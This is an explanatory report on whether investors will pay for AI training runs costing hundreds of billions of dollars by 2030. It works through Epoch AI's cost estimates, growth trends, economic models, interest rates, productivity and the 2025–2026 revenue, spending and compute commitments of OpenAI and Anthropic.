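# Whether investors will fund AI training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030

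## What a training run costing hundreds of billions would mean

Companies create AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips, linked into a cluster, process a huge body of text and other data continuously for months. The model's internal settings change slightly with every batch of data. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. Developers have enlarged their biggest runs about fourfold a year since 2010, because larger runs have so far produced more capable models. If that pace continues until 2030, the hardware for one run will cost about $200 billion. Whether investors would pay that much depends heavily on whether they would be funding a cluster that can be used for years or a single model.

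### The 2024 estimate and its scope

The figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, published in August 2024. They examined four possible limits on the growth of training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as chips pass results to one another. Power looked likely to become a limit first, followed by chip manufacturing, but they found that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably still be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. The same factor separates GPT-4 from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text.

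Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They sketched an argument for spending that much, based on the value of automating human labour, but left a thorough analysis of investment decisions outside their scope. They thought it "at least plausible" that companies or governments would pay, which was enough reason to do the study. Their work is therefore evidence that such a run could be built, but it offers only a preliminary case that someone would finance it.

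### How the price comes to $200 billion

The price estimate is in a footnote and is based on the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2024. At 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that Epoch AI expected to become standard for training, an H100 can perform about 2e15 operations a second. The estimate assumes 40% utilisation because real runs fall well short of that peak. One H100 would then perform a little over 6e21 FLOP in three months, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 30 million of them.

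A training run in 2030 would use better chips than the H100, and so would need fewer than 30 million of them. Epoch assumed that the performance of leading chips rises 44% a year, or by a factor of 8.9 over six years, so about 3.4 million chips of 2030 would do the work of 30 million H100s. It also assumed that the price of a leading chip rises 10% a year, or by a factor of 1.77 over the same period. The footnote gives no starting price, but at $30,000, the price of an H100 elsewhere in the report, each chip of 2030 would cost about $53,000 and 3.4 million would cost about $180 billion, which Epoch rounds to $200 billion.

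The sum depends directly on how long the run lasts. Twice the time means half the chips and half the bill. The same arithmetic gives these prices for a 2e29 FLOP run:

| Length of run | H100-equivalents needed | Chips of 2030 | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 45 million | 5.0 million | $270 billion |
| 3 months | 30 million | 3.4 million | $180 billion |
| 6 months | 15 million | 1.7 million | $90 billion |
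| 9 months | 10 million | 1.1 million | $60 billion |

A developer can save money by extending a training run only up to a point, because algorithms and chips keep improving and a rival who starts later can finish with a better model. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that this point comes at about nine months, with a 90% interval from six to fourteen months. The training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit around 2027. It may never do so, since *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's September 2025 report, cites more recent accounts that the length of leading runs has settled at about two months. At that length, the chips for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost more than the headline figure.

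The estimate also covers only the chips, not the rest of the servers, the network that joins them, the buildings, the electricity or the staff. Sevilla and colleagues separately estimated that if developers had to pay for new gas-fired plants and their fuel, a cluster of H100s would cost about 20% more. They expected this added cost to reach 40% by 2030, because chips' price per computation falls faster than their energy use per computation, so each dollar of chips draws more electricity. That would add $72 billion to a chip bill of $180 billion.

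Later figures suggest that the omissions are even larger. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost a similar amount, $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts. Under the 2024 power assumptions, a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need nearly 13 gigawatts in 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the complete site would cost about $480 billion. For a seven-month run, the length behind Epoch's central power estimate of 6 gigawatts, it would cost about $230 billion. These sums are rough because they apply 2026 prices to 2030, when a gigawatt of chips may well be cheaper. On these figures, though, "hundreds of billions" fairly describes the cost of the complete site even for a fairly long run, where the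 chips alone would cost less than $100 billion.

### The price of the cluster and the cost of one model

None of these figures is the cost of a single model, because a cluster lasts much longer than a three-month training run. Suppose a cluster costs $200 billion and loses its value evenly over four years. A three-month run takes up one sixteenth of that time, and so uses $12.5 billion of the cluster's value. Spreading an asset's price over its life is called amortisation, so $12.5 billion is the run's amortised training cost, to which the cost of energy can be added. The rest of the cluster's life is available for other training runs, experiments, and inference, which means running finished models for customers.

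The amortised cost of $12.5 billion assumes that the cluster stays useful for four years. If new chips made it obsolete after two, the cost would be $25 billion. The length of the run doesn't affect this cost. Training on half as many chips for twice as long would halve the purchase price, making the cluster easier to finance, but would also use up twice as much of the chips' life.

A three-month run would cost $200 billion in this sense only if its cluster cost $3.2 trillion. So a forecast of "$200 billion training runs" can be right about the price of the cluster but sixteen times too high for what a developer spends on a model. Both figures matter to investors. Whoever buys the cluster has to pay the full price before the model exists, and is betting on several years of demand for computing. A developer that rents the cluster for three months risks much less money.

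In 2025, Epoch distinguished the cost of a cluster from the cost of an individual model. According to *AI in 2030*, the clusters for the largest models of 2030 would require about $200 billion, close to 1% of the yearly output of the United States, while the amortised cost of individual models would be "billions of dollars". The distinction is easy to miss because the executive summary mentions only models that "require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars". The accompanying article, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives looser figures of over $100 billion for clusters and about 1e29 FLOP for training runs, half the size of the 2024 target.

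Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*. According to a notice in the report, the views are the authors' own, but Google DeepMind trains models of this kind and has an interest in people believing that growth will continue. This is a limited concern for the cost projection, which follows from growth rates that Epoch had already measured and published.

### How fast each cost has grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 AI clusters from 2019 to 2025, is the main source on purchase price. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year. In June 2022 the most expensive cluster was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which cost $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which the AI company xAI had equipped with 200,000 chips for about $7 billion. Epoch AI projects that if costs keep growing at the same rate, the leading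 cluster will cost $200 billion by mid-2030. It would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power.

The projection is weaker confirmation of the 2024 footnote than it looks, even though it starts independently from what buyers have paid rather than from the size of a future run. It implies 2 million chips at $100,000 each, including each chip's share of the other hardware, while the footnote implies 3.4 million at $53,000. Because the two methods differ so much on the number and price of chips, they reached similar totals partly by luck.

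The amortised cost has risen faster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that it has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and *AI in 2030* gives 2.5-fold. In Epoch AI's table of individual models, which counts hardware and energy but not salaries, GPT-4 cost $40 million and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $500 million, both in 2023 dollars. Only about half of such spending goes on the chips themselves. The omission of salaries matters because Cottier and colleagues found staff to be among the largest expenses in developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

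Longer training runs can explain the difference between the two growth rates. If clusters become 1.9 times as expensive each year and each run occupies its cluster for 1.4 times as long, the amortised cost of a model should rise about 2.7-fold a year, near the measured rate. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in the cost of a model should therefore slow to the rate for clusters, unless developers devote more clusters to each run. If growth doesn't slow, and costs rise 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, one model would cost about $49 billion in mid-2030. Epoch's "billions of dollars" is therefore low relative to its own trend, though $49 billion is still well short of hundreds of billions.

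### What the figures of 2026 change

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives newer rates. Under these rates, a run of 2e29 FLOP looks cheaper than it did in 2024, but the trend now points to a larger run in 2030.

| Growth per year | Earlier figure | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4x | 5x |
| Cost of training | 2.4x to 2.5x | 3.5x |
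| Chip performance per dollar | 1.31x | 1.49x |

The earlier figure in the last row follows from the footnote's assumptions of 44% better and 10% more expensive chips. Had Epoch AI used 1.49 instead for all six years, the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would have cost about $80 billion rather than $180 billion. That is probably too optimistic. Epoch found that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and an average that includes one such jump is an unreliable guide to the next four years.

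If spending grew at the faster rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from Grok 4's $500 million to about $260 billion by mid-2030. With compute growing fivefold a year, that run would use 1.6e30 FLOP, eight times the 2024 target and close to the top of the range that Sevilla and colleagues thought the power supply could support. Even if the run lasted nine months, the cluster would have to cost about $1.4 trillion. The evidence for the starting point is also limited, because Grok 4 was still the largest run in the public record when Epoch AI summarised its findings in 2026. Epoch AI's page on training costs still gives the older growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. The $260 billion figure is better read as a measure of how quickly spending has grown lately than as a forecast.

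If data centres keep growing at their recent pace, a single site would have enough computing power for a 2e29 FLOP run by about 2030, an estimate that does not depend on prices. Completing the run in three months would require the equivalent of 30 million H100s. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and it expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth from there at the same pace would bring a site to 30 million in late 2029. At 2.3-fold a year, the low end of Epoch's simulations, a site would reach that size in the middle of 2030. The owner of such a site may divide it among many tasks instead of using it all for one training run, and a developer may also link several smaller sites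 for a single run.

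## The argument from the value of automating labour

Epoch AI's case that someone might pay for a $200 billion cluster rests on what the world pays for human work. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.
2. If AI can substitute for them, those who fund it could capture a fraction of that money.
3. Even a small fraction, received every year, is worth trillions of dollars.
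4. Investing trillions of dollars in such AI would therefore be justified.

A run of 2e29 FLOP may not produce AI that can substitute for workers, and the owners of such AI may keep little of the money that employers save. One way to test the argument is to calculate what share of the $60 trillion investors would have to collect, for how long and with what probability, to get their money back.

### What share of wages would repay the cost

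Investors who want a 10% annual return on $200 billion, with income starting a year after they pay, would need profits of $53 billion a year for five years or $33 billion a year for ten. Either annual figure is less than 0.1% of $60 trillion. If they expect only a one-in-ten chance of success, the profits from success have to be ten times as large.

| Amount invested | Chance of success | Share of wages needed for 5 years | Share needed for 10 years |
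|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 100% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| $200 billion | 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| $200 billion | 1% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| $2 trillion | 100% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| $2 trillion | 10% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| $2 trillion | 1% | 88% | 54% |

The argument supports a $200 billion cluster even at poor odds, since a one-in-ten chance of keeping 0.9% of the wage bill as profit for five years would be enough to justify the investment. At the same odds, a $2 trillion cluster would require profits of $5.3 trillion a year. If the income started ten years later, every share in the table would be 2.6 times as large. These shares are profit, so the owners would first have to cover the cost of running the AI, including new chips every few years.

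### What people would give up for earlier automation

The wage bill leaves out the value of faster economic growth. In Appendix F of the 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated how much consumption people would sacrifice to have full automation sooner. The calculation treats the population as one person who consumes an amount c every year until year T, when automation arrives and consumption becomes infinite. The person's satisfaction in a given year, or utility, is −c^(−γ), where γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1, utility is simply −1/c. It is always negative but approaches zero as consumption grows, so every year after automation counts as zero. A discount factor β (beta) of 0.98 gives each year 2% less weight than the one before. The total over all years is then:

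V = −c^(−γ) × (1 − β^(T+1)) / (1 − β)

Suppose that automation would come in year 30, and that spending on AI could bring it forward to year 20. The person is indifferent between the two when V is equal in both cases. If c₁ is consumption during the shorter wait and c₂ consumption during the longer one, that happens when:

c₁ / c₂ = [(1 − 0.98^21) / (1 − 0.98^31)]^(1/γ) = 0.346 / 0.465 = 0.74

The person would therefore accept 26% less consumption in every year of the shorter wait. US consumption is around $18.75 trillion a year, and Epoch AI put the reduction at about $4.7 trillion, though the unrounded figure of 25.7% gives $4.8 trillion.

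Epoch AI called its assumptions aggressive. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

| Assumptions | Consumption given up | US equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| As in Appendix F | 25.7% | $4.8 trillion |
| Discount rate of 5% | 17% | $3.2 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | 7.4% | $1.4 trillion |
| γ of 2 | 14% | $2.6 trillion |
| Automation doubles consumption instead of making it infinite | 15% | $2.8 trillion |
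| Automation raises consumption by only 2% | 0.7% | $130 billion |
| One chance in ten that the spending works | 2.6% | $480 billion |
| Automation in year 29 instead of 30 | 2.3% | $440 billion |
| Automation in year 9 instead of 10 | 8.2% | $1.5 trillion |

Infinite consumption is the strangest assumption, but it affects the result less than one might expect because this kind of utility cannot exceed zero, however wealthy people become. The result depends much more on how much sooner the spending brings about automation and how likely it is to do so.

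A cluster is also a one-time expense, which is easier to justify than a sacrifice repeated every year. On the original assumptions, giving up $200 billion once would be worthwhile if it brought automation forward by about a week, and giving up $2 trillion would be worthwhile if it brought automation forward by eleven weeks. But all American consumers would share the gain from earlier automation, while the buyer of the cluster would pay the whole cost.

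### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, treats the same trade-off much more fully. In the model, investment funds chips and research, which make larger training runs possible. Larger runs let AI automate more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner sets global investment to maximise a typical household's long-run consumption.

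The planner spends more than 10% of world output on computing, about 50 times the level in early 2025. With the default settings, it immediately devotes 20% of output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the economist Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the optimal investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion.

The assumptions in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), help explain these sums. By default, the planner knows exactly how much computation each stage of automation will take. In the model, AI can eventually do any task, including physical work that would really require robots, and training data never runs short. The model also leaves out competing firms, prices and interest rates.

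Users of the model can turn on some corrections. Potlogea and Ho first made research on chips and software appear ten times less productive to the planner, to represent benefits that spill over to competitors, and investment in 2025 barely changed. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, and investment fell from 24% of world output to 15%. They took the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but could not explain why actual investment was so much lower.

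The first correction is a weak test of whether investors would capture enough of the value, because it lowers the perceived return on research while the planner still counts the full value of the work that additional chips can do. A private owner might collect only a tenth of that value. The gap between the model's results and actual spending is another reason to doubt the model as a guide to investors' behaviour. Epoch AI advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

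### Who would collect the gains

Investors' returns come from profits, and competition can turn most of a technology's value into lower prices. If several developers have AI that can do a job as well as a person, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price approaches the cost of running the AI. Imitators add to the pressure on prices when they can offer a similar model without paying for the original research.

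If AI did all the world's work at a tenth of present wages, employers would pay $6 trillion a year for it, and they or their customers would keep the other $54 trillion. A $2 trillion investment with a one in ten chance of success would need almost 90% of the AI industry's revenue as profit for five years. A $200 billion cluster at the same odds would need about 9%. This is the best reply to the objection, but it applies to only one cluster at a time. Five developers that each built one would spend $1 trillion in total and together need five times the profit.

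Competition can also push investment above the level that would be best for society. The economist Ben Golub, reviewing GATE for Epoch AI, noted that in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on monopoly profits. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a similar race among households, who have a reason to build up wealth before AI labour is invented, even at a poor ordinary return, if they will control that labour in proportion to their wealth at the time. The private incentive to pay for a cluster could therefore be weaker or stronger than its value to society would justify.

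Appendix F also assumes that the spending brings automation forward. A larger training run might not do so if automation requires a new algorithm or data about physical work. It might also make little difference if a rival would have trained a similar model a month later. In Appendix F, speeding up automation by a week is enough to justify spending $200 billion, so society could accept a low chance of success. Private investors, however, can make money from a cluster that does nothing to speed up automation if it takes customers from a rival, and can lose money on one that speeds it up by a year if competitors copy the result.

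### Interest rates and the cost of capital

Expectations of rapid growth could themselves make the money more expensive. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

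Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and σ (sigma) is people's willingness to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The utility function in Appendix F corresponds to a σ of one half, which makes the interest rate rise more steeply with growth. With ρ at 2%, growth of 30% would then imply an interest rate of 62%.

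High interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits most. For a $200 billion cluster with a one in ten chance of success, raising the required return from 10% to 31% increases the share of wages needed over five years to justify the investment from 0.9% to 1.4%. If the income starts ten years later, the share rises from 2.3% to 21%. Rapid growth would also increase profits, however, and Chow and colleagues consider the net effect on share prices ambiguous. They also found that interest rates could stay low despite rapid growth in some cases, for instance if growth became much more uncertain and people saved as a precaution.

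Bond markets have not behaved as the simple version of the argument predicts. In their original post on the subject, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not show up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

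*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Investors may have lowered their growth expectations, but Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors raised them. For example, the gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for safe assets.

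Interest rates have nevertheless risen for other reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the US natural interest rate (the inflation-adjusted rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed) have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. News about AI does not explain the increase, because their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the days around AI releases. Data-centre construction affects rates more directly, by adding to demand for capital, but Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, found that weaker housing investment was offsetting this effect for now.

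If AI automates labour, developers that depend on shareholders could face a high cost of capital even while governments borrow at almost no interest. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) outlines a model in which automation raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In the same model, the extra return that shareholders require for taking risk rises from 6% to more than 20%.

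### Whether productivity gains would come in time

Even a developer with cheap capital needs customers who gain enough from AI to pay for it. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) estimated how large that gain must be. In the paper's example, digital firms make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI, which raises productivity by 3% in the other nine tenths and total output by 2.7%. If the digital firms collect all the gain, they break even in an economy of $37 trillion. If they collect half, they need an economy about twice as large, roughly the size of all advanced economies combined. Martens concluded that productivity in those economies would have to grow by 3% a year, about double the current rate, to sustain the trend in AI costs until 2030.

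This test is too strict because it compares the whole investment with a single year's gain. A business that becomes 3% more productive usually stays that way. If the gain lasted four years, a rise of about 0.75% would repay the same $1 trillion, assuming half the benefit went to AI firms and ignoring interest. The paper also overstates the burden on the economy by equating AI investment of $2.5 trillion in 2030 with 7% of world output. On its own projections, that sum would be 7% of world investment and less than 2% of output.

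The size of the gain is much less certain. Martens cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.5% over a decade, and economists at Goldman Sachs, who expected nearly 10%. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how many tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each. Across the advanced economies, a 0.5% gain would be worth about $375 billion a year. If the gain built up evenly over ten years and AI firms kept half its value, they would collect about $1 trillion in total. Even on Acemoglu's estimate, they could therefore pay for one $200 billion cluster, but hardly for several competing ones and the cost of running them.

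US productivity data have not settled the disagreement. In 2026 Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, wrote that output per hour was growing fairly fast, but doubted that the growth would last or that it came from genuine innovation. Klein also found that new software had so far had little effect on standard measures of technological progress. The growth that Martens required has a precedent. The US boom that began in the mid-1990s lifted productivity growth from 1.7% to 3.6% a year for about eight years, according to Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026).

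Slow productivity gains so far do not rule out large ones later. Martens describes a "J-curve" in which new technology lowers productivity at first, because firms pay for reorganisation and training before they see the benefits. This pattern is a stronger reason for optimism about AI in general than for buying a particular cluster. If the gains take ten years to arrive, chips bought in 2030 will be obsolete by then, and the owners of later clusters will collect the profits.

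### Whether worthwhile investment gets funded

Appendix F and GATE are about what would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but companies and governments will build a cluster only if they expect to benefit themselves and can raise the money in time. The investment that would be best for society can far exceed what investors commit. GATE's planner, for example, would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, which, as Potlogea and Ho remarked, makes the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project look puny.

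Investors may also fund clusters that are not worthwhile. Martens argues that large technology companies keep spending because none wants to miss an opportunity that a rival might take. The United States and China also have a military motive, which could lead them to pay for AI regardless of its commercial return.

Heavy spending is better evidence of what companies believe or fear than of what they will earn. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* estimates that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold to justify the investment projected for the five largest US technology firms. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cautions that the beliefs that would make this spending rational may be false, and that the estimate is too high if the firms are overbuilding or racing to shut out rivals.

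Epoch AI did not expect the promise of full automation to persuade investors by itself. It thought earlier results might convince them, such as a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion within a year of its release, or AI that could fit into existing workflows and work independently in the background.

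## What AI developers earn and what they spend on training

To pass the test that Epoch AI suggested in 2024, GPT-5 had to earn more than $20 billion between its release in August 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion over roughly that period, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If it rose by a steady percentage each month, OpenAI took in about $24 billion. Its calendar-year revenue, $13 billion for 2025 and roughly $36 billion expected for 2026, gives the same estimate.

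OpenAI as a company therefore passed the mark, but nobody can say how much of its revenue came from GPT-5, because customers pay for subscriptions and for access to a changing range of models. The run rate was already $13 billion when GPT-5 came out, so only about $11 billion of the year's revenue was above that level. But without a new model, OpenAI might have lost existing customers to rivals. Its revenue may also understate what its models earn, since Microsoft licenses them for its own products.

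GPT-5 is also an awkward test of Epoch AI's question, which was whether the earnings from one large training run would persuade investors to pay for a larger one. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so its success is better evidence that people will pay for capable AI than that they will pay for bigger training runs.

### Revenue growth since 2025

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI developers' revenue would triple every year, but it has grown faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Tripling would have brought it to $90 billion by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had also expected $90 billion. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months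 of AI forecasts in October 2026, put the figure at $100 billion by July.

Anthropic accounts for most of the recent growth. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Its growth has slowed, with quarterly revenue rising 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 1.5-fold between the second and third. Even at the slower pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

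Annual tripling could hardly continue until 2030, because it would turn $105 billion into $8.5 trillion by that summer, about 14% of what the world's workers earn in a year. OpenAI's projections imply growth of about 1.8-fold a year from 2026 to 2030.

### OpenAI's losses and plans

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue, according to Financial Times figures summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development, and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. Revenue was $3 billion above the company's target. Investors have been willing to cover the gap between spending and revenue, and in early 2026 they put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, in the largest private funding round on record.

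OpenAI plans to spend much more. In a July 2026 presentation, also reported by the Financial Times, it projected that it would spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and that annual revenue would rise to $350 billion over the same period. It expected free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) to total minus $278 billion over the five years. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it will total about $760 billion, less than the projected spending on compute and infrastructure alone. The $122 billion funding round would cover less than half of the cash shortfall.

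OpenAI's plans have also changed quickly. In February it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030, and its July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. The projected cash shortfall fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, which Stan attributes to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, when it had reason to look like a large and growing customer, so the $856 billion is better evidence of what it hopes to spend than of money it has secured.

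### Anthropic's prospectus

More detailed accounts are available for Anthropic in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a public sale of shares, and in two November amendments. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first-half figures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the compute cost for the second quarter, so the first-quarter cost can be worked out. The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The 2025 figures come from an earlier draft, described in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

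| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% | Loss of $8 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

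By the middle of 2026, revenue from customers thus covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs. The company said it had returned to a loss mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and its obligation to the holders grew as the company became more valuable. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing costs. Computing costs cannot explain most of that loss, because they were already included in the quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

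Anthropic also has a large reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and calculated free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half. In November the company set terms for a share sale of up to $64 billion and a separate placement of $26 billion.

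### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total for its compute commitments blank, so journalists calculated their own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had already published a total based on the draft. The totals differ because some people counted only commitments Anthropic cannot cancel, while others included optional or unfinished deals.

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
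|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $518 billion | Almazora | Deals with six partners in the draft, about 80% of them binding |
| $542 to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest starting from 2028 to 2031 |
| $750 billion | Parekh | Deals in the draft, with up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
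| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough total from the October prospectus |

Anthropic supplied its own total of $895.4 billion in the first amendment, on 2 November, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The total includes purchases and leases signed after the end of September, and almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion is the relevant figure for training runs this decade.

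Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Anthropic could cancel most of that spending with 90 days' notice, according to the draft prospectus.

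Anthropic's near-term payments look manageable. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, which is less than its reserves and about equal to its revenue over a year at the third-quarter level. From October 2027 through the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its recent rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected. If it still does, management must consider growth of this size quite likely.

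Both companies rent most of their computing power. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A developer's promise to pay lets another company finance the hardware.

### The small share that goes into final training runs

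AI developers spend most of their compute budgets on work other than training the models that customers use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. Only about $500 million of the research budget went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and unreleased models.

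GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. These are rental costs, so they are closer to the amortised cost of a run than to the price of its cluster.

The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over time. It assumed OpenAI spread them over two years. If OpenAI spread them over four, the research budget would be $7 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall from about 10% to 7%.

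*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI, with research computing budgets of $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation better than Z.ai, but three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

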